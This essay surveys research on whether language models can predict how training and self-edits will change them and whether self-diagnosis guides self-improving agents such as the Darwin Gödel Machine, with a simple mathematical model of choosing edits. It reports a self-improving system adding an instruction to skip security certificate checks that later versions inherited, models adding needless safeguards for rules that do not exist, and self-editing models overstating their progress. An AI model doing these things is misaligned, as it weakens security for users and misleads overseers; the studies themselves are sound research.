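A language model that selected its own fine-tuning data would have to forecast the effects of training on it, including effects that seem unrelated to the data. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) found that training models to be cooperative made them more willing to comply with harmful requests. Researchers have worked much more on forecasting such effects from outside the model than on asking models to forecast changes to themselves.

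Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned three models to show one trait at a time, from a set of 24, and measured how the other traits changed. They also asked each model whether fine-tuning on one trait would raise, lower or not affect another. The models predicted the direction correctly 60% of the time, compared with 64% for Claude Opus 5.5, an outside model.

Experiments gave better forecasts than either model's opinion. Claude's best predictions of how much each trait would change had a rank correlation of about 0.35 with the results. Telling a model to act as though it had the trait and measuring its other traits gave a correlation of 0.58. Fine-tuning the other models in the same way and using those results as the forecast gave 0.71. An agent could run the prompting test on itself without changing any weights.

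*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could predict if a set of training data would make a model noticeably more prone to a given fault, such as deception or flattery. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, models forecasting the effects of their own training scored 0.448, and leading models forecasting as outsiders scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

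Chen and colleagues reached 0.801 with a system that learned from the results of earlier fine-tuning. A language model reads the data and rates how strongly and broadly they encourage misbehaviour. A simple statistical formula then combines these ratings with how often the fault appeared in other models and how prone the target model already is to it. The target model does not have to predict anything about itself.

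The poor self-forecasts do not prove that models lack privileged access to how training will affect them. Chen and colleagues point out that the models forecasting their own training were weaker than the outside forecasters, so they may have been worse at forecasting in general. The test also measured faults with multiple-choice questions, so the statistical system's advantage might not carry over to open conversation.

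Outside models do much better on some questions. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts for 64 datasets with side effects of varying predictability. A leading model was right 86% of the time when identifying a behaviour that the data would cause, compared with 63% for machine-learning researchers and 50% for guessing. Recognising a likely behaviour may be easier than deciding whether a named fault will increase by enough to matter.

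An agent could also begin its training and use the early results to predict the outcome. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long et al., 2026) combined a short trial run with a description of the data to predict how well a fine-tuned model would perform. This method outperformed the alternatives tested across more than 1,300 runs, all on one model. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) tested whether language models could predict the rest of a training run from its first 20%, its settings and its code. The best models predicted well, and records of related runs reduced their error on smooth curves by 39%, but no method reliably predicted which runs would fail. These models were not predicting their own training, but an agent doing so could use the same kind of evidence.

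### Models' estimates of what they can do

To decide which of its abilities to improve, a model needs to identify the tasks it does badly. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying. All the models were overconfident, although most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they could solve.

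The problem persists in newer models. *Blind Spots* (2026) tested models on tasks carried out by typing commands into a computer. On the easier of two sets, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. The models lowered their predictions on the harder set, but not by enough.

How accurately a model judges its own abilities depends on how researchers ask. In tests of 12 models on 38 tasks, *Beyond Confidence* (2026) found that a model's ratings of its ability, or of the effort a task required, predicted correct answers better than its stated confidence did. But *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' ratings were comparatively unreliable when they rated their skill from a description of a whole type of task. An agent deciding what to practise would probably ask itself that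 kind of broad question.

A record of past behaviour helps with prediction, but models do not seem to have any special ability to interpret their own record. Blandfort and Pawar showed models how they had behaved in some situations and asked them to predict their behaviour in others. The predictions had a correlation of 0.19 with the models' actual behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4 did better with the same records, reaching 0.28. Models also described themselves as less likely to behave harmfully than "capable AI agents in general", but this did not make their predictions more accurate.

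Barkan and colleagues asked ten models to update their estimated chance of success as they worked through long programming problems. The estimates did not reliably improve with more time on the task. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Models that reasoned at length before acting predicted their success no better than models that did not.

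Information about actual results was more useful to some models. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine programming contracts, each paying a dollar for success and costing a dollar for failure. They chose the tasks so that a model could solve about half of them. GPT-4.1 kept accepting almost everything and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures and began accepting only about half of the contracts, which raised its profits. But it became no better at telling which tasks it could do. It had become more cautious in general, which helped it decide when to decline work but would not have helped it identify which skills to improve.

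## What inaccurate self-knowledge costs, in a simple model

An agent choosing a change to itself can misjudge which changes would help, and it can trust its own judgement too much. Claude Sonnet 3.5's experience with the contracts helped it only with the second mistake. A small mathematical model, with numbers invented for illustration, shows how much harm each mistake can do.

### Choosing the edit that looks best

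Suppose an agent is considering *n* possible edits to itself. Each edit has a true effect, measured in points on whatever scale the agent cares about. These effects follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, which measures how widely they vary. The agent has only estimates of the true effects, and the correlation between the two is *r*. An *r* of 0 means the estimates are worthless, and an *r* of 1 means they rank every edit correctly. The agent adopts the edit with the highest estimate.

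To find the expected gain, put the estimates on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of *n* random draws on this scale has an average value, *m*, which depends only on *n*. It is 0.56 for two edits, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. An edit whose estimate is *z* standard deviations above the mean has a true effect of μ + *r*σ*z* on average. Putting *m* in place of *z* gives:

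*expected gain = μ + rσm*

Animal breeders use the same *r*σ*m* term to predict how much breeding from the best sires will improve a flock, as in *Genotype-by-Environment Interactions and Response to Selection for Milk Production Traits*, a study of dairy sheep.

Suppose μ is −1, σ is 2 and *n* is 10. The average edit is then harmful, and only about 31% of edits help. An agent that adopts the edit that looks best loses 0.38 points on average if *r* = 0.2, but gains 0.54 if *r* = 0.5 and 1.77 if *r* = 0.9. It breaks even when *r* is just under a third, and below that it would do better to make no edit.

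The average edit can do more harm than assumed here, as Hu and Tang (2026) found in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* when small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. On a task of sorting questions by the kind of answer they call for, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction raised accuracy by 5.6 points on average. Later rewrites lowered it by an average of 9.4 points, with a standard deviation of 7.1. By the formula, a model that had to adopt one of four such later rewrites would lose about 2 points on average even if it always identified the best one. At the first rewrite, it could have picked at random and still gained on average. How much an agent needs to know about itself therefore depends partly on how much room for improvement it has left.

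Researchers have measured something close to *r* for predictions about machine-learning experiments. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five models how much each of 269 ideas would change the score of a small machine-learning program. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.70 for Claude Opus 5.5, 0.64 for Claude Fable 5.1, 0.62 for GPT-6 Astra, 0.42 for GLM-5.3 and 0.36 for Kimi K3. All five are above the break-even point in the example. But the ideas were changes to other programs, not to the models themselves, and the researchers had asked for half of them to make the score worse. That probably made good and bad ideas easier to tell apart than they would be for an agent trying to improve.

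Other results are nearer to break-even. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the better of two machine-learning solutions without running them 61.5% of the time, and GPT-5.1 did so 58.8%. If the quality of solutions follows a bell curve, these rates correspond to *r* values of about 0.35 and 0.27. Claude's forecasts in the fine-tuning study by Hunter and colleagues were similarly accurate.

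An agent can raise *r* by consulting past results. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), records of earlier experiments in the same environment raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual gains by 0.27 on average. In the example, an increase of that size would turn the average loss of 0.38 at *r* = 0.2 into a gain of about 0.45.

Considering more edits also helps, but the benefit grows slowly and depends on *r*. An agent with *r* = 0.2 would need about a hundred candidates to break even, and one with *r* = 0 would lose a point on average however many it considered. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) presents a similar model of drug discovery, where very few candidates succeed. In that model, raising the correlation between a screening test and the outcome in patients by 0.1 often improved the choice of candidates more than screening ten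 times as many. The number of candidates matters more in the self-change example, because it counts average gains instead of rare successes. At *r* = 0.5, going from ten candidates to a hundred adds about 0.97 points, while raising *r* to 0.6 adds 0.31. The 0.97 figure assumes that the extra ninety candidates are really different from the first ten.

### Knowing how far to trust oneself

So far the agent has had to adopt an edit. Now suppose it can decline, and that it knows μ, σ and its own *r*. It forecasts a gain of μ + *r*σ*z* for each edit and adopts the best one only if its forecast is above zero. With *r* = 0.2, an edit must look at least 2.5 standard deviations better than average to be adopted, and the best of ten rarely does.

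| *r* | Average gain if it always adopts the best-looking edit | How often it acts if it knows *r* and can decline | Average gain if it knows *r* and can decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.38 | 6% | +0.01 |
| 0.5 | +0.54 | 82% | +0.59 |
| 0.9 | +1.77 | 97% | +1.78 |

An agent with very poor self-knowledge therefore loses nothing on average, provided it knows how poor its self-knowledge is. But it gains less than it could, since an agent with *r* = 1 would gain about 2.1 points from the same ten edits. Almost half of the few edits that the agent with *r* = 0.2 adopts make it worse, though the good ones slightly outweigh the bad.

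An agent whose *r* is 0.2 but that believes it is 0.9 acts 97% of the time and expects to gain about 1.8 points, but loses 0.36. Its estimates are no worse than the cautious agent's, so the whole loss comes from overconfidence. Underconfidence does no harm, but it leads the agent to miss gains. An agent whose *r* is 0.5 but that believes it is 0.2 gains only about 0.11 points on average instead of 0.59, because it turns down most of the edits that would have helped.

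In the model, accuracy (*r*) is separate from *calibration*. An agent is calibrated if its forecasts are right on average, so that the edits it expects to gain it a point do so on average. An agent that forecast −1 for every edit in the example would be perfectly calibrated but could not tell which edit to choose.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes training a small language-model agent to state its chance of success at each step of its tasks. Its average confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%, depending on the training method, which was closer to its actual success rate of 5.7%. Much of this improvement came from learning that success was rare, but the agent also got better at telling promising steps from hopeless ones. Among the 10% of early steps where it was most confident, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

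The contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues shows how overconfidence can spoil otherwise sensible decisions. The models' choices were roughly rational given the chances of success they stated, so better reasoning about risk would have helped little. But their estimates of those chances stayed too high even after they had failed about half the time.

The same predictions can look too cautious or too optimistic, depending on whether we start from the result or from the prediction. Bansal and colleagues start from the result and conclude that models underestimate large changes, because when an idea improved a score by 2 units, Opus 5.5 had predicted about 1.2 on average. But an agent choosing an edit has only the prediction, and starting from there, the models were too optimistic about the ideas they favoured. The published figures imply that an idea Opus 5.5 predicted would add 1 unit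 added about 0.8 on average, and one that Kimi K3 predicted would add 1 unit added about 0.6.

### The optimizer's curse

Even an agent whose estimates are right on average will usually gain less than it expected from the edit it picks. Smith and Winkler proved this for decisions in general in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Every estimate contains some error, and the highest of several estimates is likely to be one whose error made the option look better than it was.

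The expected disappointment can be large. In a correction to the original figures, Smith and Winkler (2007) put it at 0.85 standard deviations of the errors for a choice between three equally good options. It falls to 0.54 when the options' true values are one standard deviation apart, because the best option is then chosen more often. The original paper had given 0.22 for that case. The disappointment grows with the number of options, and for thirty equally good ones it would be about 2 standard deviations.

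In the self-change example, suppose that the agent's estimate of each edit is the true effect plus a random error, and that *r* is 0.5. The best-looking of ten edits will then appear to offer a gain of 5.2 points on average but will deliver only 0.54. The agent can correct for this by moving each estimate towards the mean:

*forecast = μ + r² × (estimate − μ)*

This correction is called *shrinkage*. With *r* = 0.5, the agent keeps only a quarter of the difference between an estimate and the average edit, so an estimate of 5.2 becomes 0.54. An edit is then worth adopting only if its original estimate is at least 3 points better than no change. Shrinkage helps the agent decide when to decline an edit, but it doesn't change which edit ranks first, because it moves all the estimates in the same proportion. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid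 Shrinkage*, use a more elaborate version at Meta, where the product changes that do best in user trials also tend to disappoint after launch.

Meta can use a large number of earlier trials to learn how much to shrink its estimates, but a single agent has far fewer. The agent could estimate its own *r* by recording its forecasts and comparing them with what happened. But if it found a correlation of 0.5 over 20 past edits, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.07 to 0.77. That range includes agents that should almost never change themselves and agents that should usually go ahead. If the agent tries only the edits it likes, its record will also be incomplete, because it won't find out which edits it was wrong to reject.

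### Combining introspection with tests

Most agents can check an edit before committing to it. Suppose a test of the edited version correlates with the true effect at 0.8 and the agent's introspective estimate correlates at 0.3. If the errors in the two are independent, there is a simple rule for combining them. The quantity *r*²/(1 − *r*²) is the ratio of real variation to error in an estimate, and these ratios add:

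*combined ratio = 0.3²/(1 − 0.3²) + 0.8²/(1 − 0.8²) = 0.10 + 1.78 = 1.88*

Converting this back into a correlation gives 0.81. Introspection therefore adds almost nothing for an agent that has already tested all ten edits, increasing the average gain only from 1.46 to 1.49. Repeating the test with new questions would help much more, raising the correlation to 0.88.

Introspection is much more useful before testing than after it. Suppose the agent can think of 100 edits but can test only ten. Ten chosen at random have an average effect of −1. The ten with the highest introspective estimates have an average effect of about zero, even though *r* is only 0.3. Adopting the edit that then scores best in the test brings an average gain of about 2.4 points, compared with about 1.5 if the ten were chosen at random and about 3.0 if all 100 were tested. Introspection therefore adds about 0.9 points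 when used to choose which edits to test, compared with 0.03 when used after the tests.

In *Predict Before You Modify*, Xie, Xu and Jiang (2026) use forecasts at this stage, but to improve drafts instead of discarding them. Their agents rewrite their own code, and before each test a separate program predicts which tasks the rewritten agent will pass. If the predicted score, corrected for the program's average past error, is below the current agent's score, the agent revises the draft once. The program relies on the code and past results instead of introspection, but it also helps direct testing toward changes that are likely to be worth testing. The system improved faster than one without forecasts when both processed the same total amount of text.

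When changes are quick and easy to test, however, selection alone may do just as well. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), Travis Smith had a language model develop an algorithm for finding patterns in DNA. The model stated a hypothesis and a numerical prediction before each change, then compared the prediction with the result. Smith tried ten versions of this procedure and compared them with drawing separate attempts from the same model and keeping the best. Seven of the ten did no better than the separate attempts, and the most elaborate did worse while using seven to eight times as much text. The model was improving an algorithm rather than itself, and the benchmark gave quick, dependable scores. An agent that had to wait months for each result could not make many attempts and keep the best.

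Test scores are estimates too, so the optimizer's curse also applies to them. In the example, a test with a correlation of 0.8 must show an improvement of at least 0.56 points to justify an edit. The usual rule of keeping any edit that scores higher is too lenient when most edits do harm. Hu and Tang found that self-editing models that followed this rule overstated their own progress.

### Where the model breaks

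The rule for combining estimates holds only if their errors are independent. Two independent estimates that each have an *r* of 0.5 give a combined *r* of 0.63. If they share all their errors, the combined *r* stays at 0.5, and an agent that believes it has reached 0.63 is overconfident. This could easily happen to a language model that grades its own answers. If it mistakes a confident tone for a correct answer, it will favour edits that make it sound confident, then make the same mistake when it tests them and conclude that they worked. An extra check can even make the choice worse. This happens in Scannell and Bosley's drug-discovery model when a second screening test mostly agrees with the first but is only weakly related to the outcome in patients.

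The model also assumes that the effects of separate edits add up, but real edits interact. A rule telling an agent to show its working and a limit on the length of its answers might each help alone, but together they could cut off its reasoning before it reaches a conclusion. The supply of good edits also changes, as it did after the first rewrite in Hu and Tang's experiment. An agent with *r* = 0.5 that gained 0.54 points from one round therefore could not count on gaining 5.4 from ten.

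A bell curve gives rare disasters almost no probability. Suppose that one edit in a hundred, however good it looks, also causes a loss of 100 points. This lowers the expected gain from each adoption by one point, so the agent with *r* = 0.5 now loses 0.46 points on average instead of gaining 0.54. The agent would be slow to learn this from experience, because it would have about a 90% chance of adopting ten edits without a disaster. Hu and Tang saw a milder form of this problem. A few of their models' rewrites were catastrophic, and in settings with such extreme effects, a model based on the bell curve overestimated how reliably edits were selected.

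Calibration may not protect an agent over a long series of changes either. Hu and Tang tried a rule that adopted a rewrite only if its estimated gain was still positive after shrinkage. Such rules improved single decisions made with fresh test questions, but not whole runs in which the models reused the same questions. Edits to an agent's values or judgement could also change the scale on which it measures effects.

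Finally, the agent in this model can't undo the edits it adopts. If it could discover an edit's true effect and freely reverse the bad ones, even a random edit would gain it 0.40 points on average in the example, because it would keep the 31% that help and reverse the rest. If it can't undo them, it loses a point on average from a random edit. An agent that can restore an earlier copy of its instructions is close to the first situation, so it can manage with little self-knowledge. Someone who has given up a career or had surgery is closer to the second.

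## Whether self-diagnosis guides self-improving AI agents

Some AI agents already rewrite their own code, test each new version and keep the old ones. Most of these systems have a language model study past failures before it proposes a change, although in the simple model an agent that can undo its bad edits needs little self-knowledge. Researchers can check whether studying failures helps by recording which failure prompted each edit and which failures the edit repaired.

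### From proof to trial

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes an early design for a hypothetical self-improving program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with a method for solving problems, a procedure for finding proofs, and axioms that describe its hardware, code, rewards and environment. It tries pairs of rewrites and proofs until a proof shows that making the rewrite now would bring more expected reward than leaving the code as it is. Since the program would keep searching if it left the code alone, the proof must also show that it would not do better by waiting for another rewrite.

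A Gödel machine needs no diagnosis, because it rewrites its code only after proving what the rewrite will do and that the result will be better. It does need a complete and correct description of its own code. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove useful, which in practice would exclude nearly all of them. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new testing tool for an AI agent. Whether the tool helps depends on the task and on how the underlying language model was trained, and nobody knows how to prove in advance that it will help.

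Their own system, the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), replaces proof with testing. It leaves the language model's weights alone and edits the *harness*, the program around the model that supplies its instructions and tools. DGM starts with one simple coding agent and builds up an archive of altered versions by repeating this loop:

1. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring.
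2. It usually picks, at random, one task that the parent failed.
3. A reasoning model reads the log of the failed attempt and proposes an improvement.
4. The parent writes the improvement into its own code.
5. DGM tests the resulting child on coding tasks and archives it if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the original. Its changes included a tool for viewing selected lines of a file instead of the whole file, and a routine for making several attempts and choosing the best. When Zhang and colleagues made DGM always edit the latest working version instead of choosing one from the archive, the best score was only 23%.

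Zhang and colleagues describe the parent agent as analysing its own logs. But according to Rong He, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, does the analysis and also sees the results of tests hidden from the agent. O1 diagnoses the agent from evidence that any outsider could read, rather than by introspection, but the self-improvement loop could still depend on how good the diagnosis is.

### Testing DGM's diagnoses

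A rising score does not show that the diagnoses helped, because selection could have kept the lucky edits. DGM's random choice of failures allows a more direct test. If o1's diagnosis guides the edit, the child should repair the failure that o1 studied more often than it repairs the parent's other failures. Rong He calls this advantage *directedness*:

*directedness = repair rate of the failure shown − repair rate of the parent's other failures*

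The test follows the logic of a 1943 experiment by Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück, who asked whether bacteria mutate in response to a virus or regardless of it.

Rong He found 145 suitable edits in DGM's public logs. The edits fixed the failure that prompted them 8.3% of the time, compared with 11.6% for the parent agent's other failures. The difference was −3.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −8.2 to 2.0), so the edits may have been no better at fixing the failures they targeted than at fixing others. The test had a 96% chance of detecting an advantage of 10 points and a 72% chance of detecting one of 6, so it could have missed a small advantage. The edits also showed no clear tendency to help with other failures in the same programming language or software project.

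One possible reason, based on the logs, is that o1 could make the same proposal for different failures. Early in one run, it studied three failures by two parent agents and each time proposed letting the agent edit a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files. The agent that carried out a proposal also never saw the failure behind it. DGM sometimes replaced the diagnosis with a goal written by its designers, such as avoiding empty answers. Edits with these goals changed the SWE-bench score by an average of 0.34 points, compared with 0.33 for edits based on o1's diagnoses.

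DGM's score could have more than doubled even if the average edit gained nothing, because in the earlier gain formula, wide variation and repeated selection can make up for an average gain of zero. In the main SWE-bench run, a typical edit repaired about seven tasks and broke about six. The average gain was 1.1 points, but individual edits varied so much (a standard deviation of 7.2 points) that the true average could easily be zero. Rong He simulated the run with edits that had no effect on average but varied as widely as the real ones, after allowing for noise in the tests. In 2,000 simulations, the median best score was 51%, almost exactly what DGM reached. The simulations also came close to the real results for two altered versions of DGM.

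The simulation shows that selection could have produced DGM's progress without useful diagnoses, but it doesn't show that this happened. Rong He also took the spread of the edits from the same runs the simulation was meant to explain, so the close match is less impressive than a successful prediction would be.

DGM's agents did have one advantage when they edited themselves, which was that more of their attempts produced a working agent. On SWE-bench, about 49% did, compared with 33% when the original agent edited all its descendants. The gap was wider on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, at 75% against 23%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the main system's higher scores to improvements that build on one another. Rong He found that self-editing produced more candidates for selection, but found no sign that better agents made edits that raised the score more. Both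 kinds of editor used the same language model, so self-knowledge probably does not explain the difference. The altered agents may have had better editing tools.

A later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, is designed to improve selection rather than diagnosis. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it rates an agent by how well its whole line of descendants performs, which can favour an agent whose own score is mediocre.

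### Edits meant to help in general

DGM prompts o1 for an improvement that is not specific to the failed task. A defender could therefore say that the edits were not meant to fix that task in particular. A better tool for editing files helps with many tasks, and a failure may still have led o1 to suggest it.

Rong He replies that even a general edit should help most with the kind of failure that inspired it, unless all the failures have the same cause. A simple model shows how much this exception matters. Suppose the edit can reach the causes of a share *P* of the failures, and these are divided equally among *K* causes. Let *a* be the chance that the diagnosis leads to a repair of the right cause, and *s* the chance that repairing a cause fixes any one failure it produced. If we ignore accidental repairs, Rong He's formula then reduces to:

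*directedness = a × s × P × (1 − 1/K)*

With a single cause, *K* is 1 and directedness is zero, even if every diagnosis is correct, because the repair helps all the failures equally. Directedness is also low when *P* is small. In the main SWE-bench run, about 17% of failures showed clear signs of a problem in the harness, either an empty answer or more text than the model could handle. If these were the only two causes an edit could address, and *a* and *s* were both a half, directedness would be about 2 points, which is at the edge of Rong He's confidence interval. So the diagnoses may have been fairly good while no edit could have addressed most of the failures, for example because the language model could not solve the task. But the other 83% of failures could also have had causes in the harness that left no such signs, and in that case the diagnoses look worse.

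DGM did find general improvements. When Zhang and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the best agent's harness, it solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19% in the original harness. But this agent emerged from a long selection process, and the average edit did little. An agent that made one of these edits without testing it would have had roughly even odds of getting worse.

### When the editor sees its own mistakes

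In Rong He's experiment with Qwen3-4B, the model that wrote the edits had much better evidence, including the correct answer. Its revisions repaired the question it was shown far more often than the other failures. The rates were 51.9% and 27.4% when it started from sound instructions, and 60.7% and 24.4% when it started from instructions with planted errors.

Directed revisions did not always raise the overall score. The table shows the average change in percentage points over all 180 questions.

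| What the model saw before revising | Sound instructions | Instructions with planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| A failed question, its response and the correct answer | −19.0 | +5.4 |
| The name of a weak category | −38.4 | −1.2 |
| No evidence | −35.4 | −12.4 |

Seeing a failure helped in both cases, although the figures in the lower two rows come from only three to six revisions each. Revisions still made the sound instructions worse, because there was no single fault to repair. A typical revision fixed about 10 failures and broke about 44 correct answers. With planted errors, a typical revision fixed about 21 failures and broke about 11 correct answers, because changing one bad rule could repair many answers. The model also tended to edit only the rule it suspected, so it usually did not change the line about answer format.

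The planted rule to write counts in words shows how evidence can fail to correct a model's beliefs about itself. In half of the 12 cases, the model accused itself of breaking a rule it had followed, and none of the revisions undid the damage. In one diagnosis, it even noted that it had counted the fruit correctly. In 18 diagnoses of failures caused by planted rules, the model never said that a rule was wrong. It seems to have assumed that its instructions were correct and looked for the fault in its own conduct. With the rounding rule, that assumption still led to the right repair.

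The instructions had only about half a dozen lines, so the model could have found the counting fault without any diagnosis by deleting each line in turn and retesting. Accuracy on counting questions would have risen sharply when it removed the rule about counts.

In a second study, Rong He scored revisions on new questions and moved the answer-format requirements to where the model could not edit them. Revising sound instructions now lowered the score by at most a point on average. Qwen3-4B repaired a failure 20 points more often when shown that failure than when shown another from the same category. For Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, the difference was about 7 points and could have been due to chance.

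The study also tested whether directing a model to the right part of its instructions helps even when it has no relevant evidence about what went wrong. Rong He divided the instructions into seven sections and planted a faulty rounding rule in the one on arithmetic. In one condition, Qwen3-4B was given only a failure from an unrelated category, which contained no information about rounding. It repaired 8% of the new failures caused by the rule when it could rewrite all the instructions, and 65% when it could edit only the arithmetic section.

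When Qwen3-4B chose which section to revise, it picked the one for the failed question's category 63% of the time. Its revisions then gained 2.7 points more than revisions to a randomly chosen other section. Phi-4-mini chose about as well but got no measurable gain from it, so choosing the right section does not always improve results.

Results were similar for an agent that answered questions about a shop's database by writing short programs. Rong He planted bugs in the functions these programs used. The agent gained 4.4 points when it could rewrite everything, and about half of its working rewrites changed nothing. It gained 11.2 points when it could rewrite only the part responsible for the failure. The agent learned as much from another failure of the same type as from the one being measured, because both had the same cause. Directedness relative to similar failures was therefore close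 to zero even though the edits were effective, as the simple formula predicts for a shared cause.

Over eight rounds of revision and selection, the choice of method made little difference. When the instructions contained the rounding rule, accuracy rose by 13 to 15 points with all three methods: rewriting everything, editing one section, and GEPA, an established program that has a model reflect on failures and revise its instructions. None of them clearly improved the sound instructions. Each method had few runs, so small differences could have gone unnoticed, but the presence of an identifiable fault seems to matter more than the method.

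### Learning from wrong answers

If diagnosis guides improvement, false information about failures should hinder that improvement. Some programs for improving a model's instructions treat the model's written criticism as a *textual gradient*. In ordinary training, a gradient shows which way to adjust each weight to reduce the error. The analogy suggests that criticism likewise points towards better instructions, but would point elsewhere if it were based on wrong answers.

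Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested whether self-diagnosis guides improvement in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using science questions, logic puzzles and unusual arithmetic problems. The model answered a few questions, compared its answers with a key, wrote criticism and revised its instructions, then repeated the process until it had done this ten times. In some runs every answer in the key was wrong, yet accuracy on new questions was not significantly lower on any of the three sets.

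This does not prove that wrong answers are harmless, because both sets of runs could have missed a moderate loss. When the model adopted each revision untested, Melcer and colleagues ran the process 30 times per condition, which gave each comparison a 79% chance of detecting a large effect. When the model tested candidate revisions first, they ran it only five times, and that chance fell to 12%.

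However, other results from the study also count against the analogy. Training a network repeatedly on the same wrong answers would normally teach it to give them, but the model's revised instructions never led it to give the wrong answers, even after ten passes through the questions. Melcer and colleagues think the revisions mostly contain general advice, such as to reason step by step or keep the answer short. A model can arrive at that advice by looking at its own responses, regardless of the answer key.

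The evidence about failures was of some use. Asking the model to improve its instructions without showing it any questions or answers helped on the science and arithmetic questions. Feedback worked better than this on the arithmetic, and also on the logic puzzles when the model adopted revisions without testing them. In those puzzle runs, removing the answer key lowered accuracy, so even a wrong key seems to have helped, perhaps by making the model look harder for faults in its answers.

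As with Qwen3-4B's rounding rule, a false diagnosis led to a helpful change, this time in a model's instructions for solving puzzles. The puzzles asked who was telling the truth, and sometimes the correct answer was "unknown". A second model, acting as critic, wrongly claimed that one of these "unknown" puzzles had a definite solution. The resulting feedback extended that claim to all the puzzles, and the new instructions were never to accept "unknown" too soon. Accuracy rose because the model had been answering "unknown" on puzzles it could solve. The same instructions would make it less accurate on puzzles that really have no definite solution.

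Models can also diagnose failures that never occurred. In *Phantom Guardrails* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), five models read records of a simple board game and chose which safeguards to add to the playing agent. Every move in the records was legal and marked as legal. The models added a safeguard against breaking a special rule in 15 of 60 runs when the same square came up repeatedly in a few games, but in none of 60 when the records contained no pattern. They explained that repeated moves probably broke a rule, although the game had no such rule. They seem to have borrowed it from games like chess.

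Eleven of the 15 cases came from one model, GLM-5.1, so the error is not universal. It also disappeared when Wang and colleagues stated in the request that the list of rules was complete, or when they stopped describing the games as failures. The needless safeguard never changed a move, so a selection loop that rejects only edits that lower the score would keep it.

Even an accurate diagnosis can lead to a harmful edit if the test rewards the wrong thing. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment in which some test tasks used websites with self-signed security certificates, which software normally rejects. The self-improving system added a standing instruction to skip the security check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further improvement on tasks without the problem.

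### Stronger models and fuller records

The models that wrote DGM's diagnoses and edits date from 2024, and Rong He's controlled experiments used small models. Newer systems give more encouraging results, partly because they examine many failures together. *Meta-Harness* (2026) describes a system in which a coding agent repeatedly rewrites another model's harness. In a text-classification test, the researchers varied what the coding agent could see. When it saw only the scores of earlier versions, its harnesses had a median accuracy of 34.6%. Adding summaries of what had happened, written by a language model, made almost no difference (34.9%). When the agent had access to the full records of the runs, the median was 50%.

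The *Meta-Harness* comparison is the best evidence that studying failures can guide improvement. It does not contradict the result for DGM, because Rong He measured whether an edit repaired the failure that prompted it, whereas the *Meta-Harness* comparison measured whether the records led to better harnesses overall. The summaries added surprisingly little. They resemble the self-reports an agent might leave for its future self, and they seem to have lost whatever made the full records useful.

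Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, explain that a single failure is poor evidence because a failed run may combine a random slip, such as a mistyped command, with a real fault in the harness, and the log has no labels to tell them apart. A fault is easier to identify when it recurs across many tasks, or when the same task succeeds under one version of the harness and fails under another. If the agent finds the correct fix but its editing tool rejects it, the fault is probably in the harness. If the tools work and every attempt still fails, the model may lack the ability.

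Shah and Kathrotia also ran an experiment with recent Google models. Gemini 4 Carbon studied the failures of Gemini 3.8 Flash on software problems and tried to improve Flash's harness. With the original harness, Flash solved 2 of 40 new problems. In one version of the experiment, Carbon could only write rules in plain text. Its first rule was not to finish with an empty or untested change. This was a sensible response to the failures, but Flash did not follow it. The share of runs that ended without proper checking rose from 15% to 30% in one of the two software projects. Overall, Flash solved only 1 of the 40 problems.

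When Carbon could edit the harness's code one part at a time, with a test before each edit took effect, Flash solved 16 of the 40. The new code prevented Flash from finishing until it had made a change and tested it. Much the same diagnosis therefore worked when code enforced it, although it had failed as advice. Similarly, a person who knows that they snack when bored may do better by not buying snacks than by resolving to resist them.

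Testing proposed edits before accepting them also helped. Carbon proposed raising the number of steps Flash could take, which improved Flash's results on the practice problems but worsened them on a separate set, so the system rejected the edit. However, rewriting the whole harness at once without such tests solved 17 of the 40 problems at nearly ten times the cost per problem, so here the tests improved efficiency more than accuracy.

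Neither study shows that models diagnose themselves well. Carbon diagnosed a different, weaker model, and Shah and Kathrotia did not test edits made without the failure records. They also cite experiments in which mid-sized models proposed edits about as good as those of the strongest models, which suggests that more capable models are not automatically better at diagnosis.

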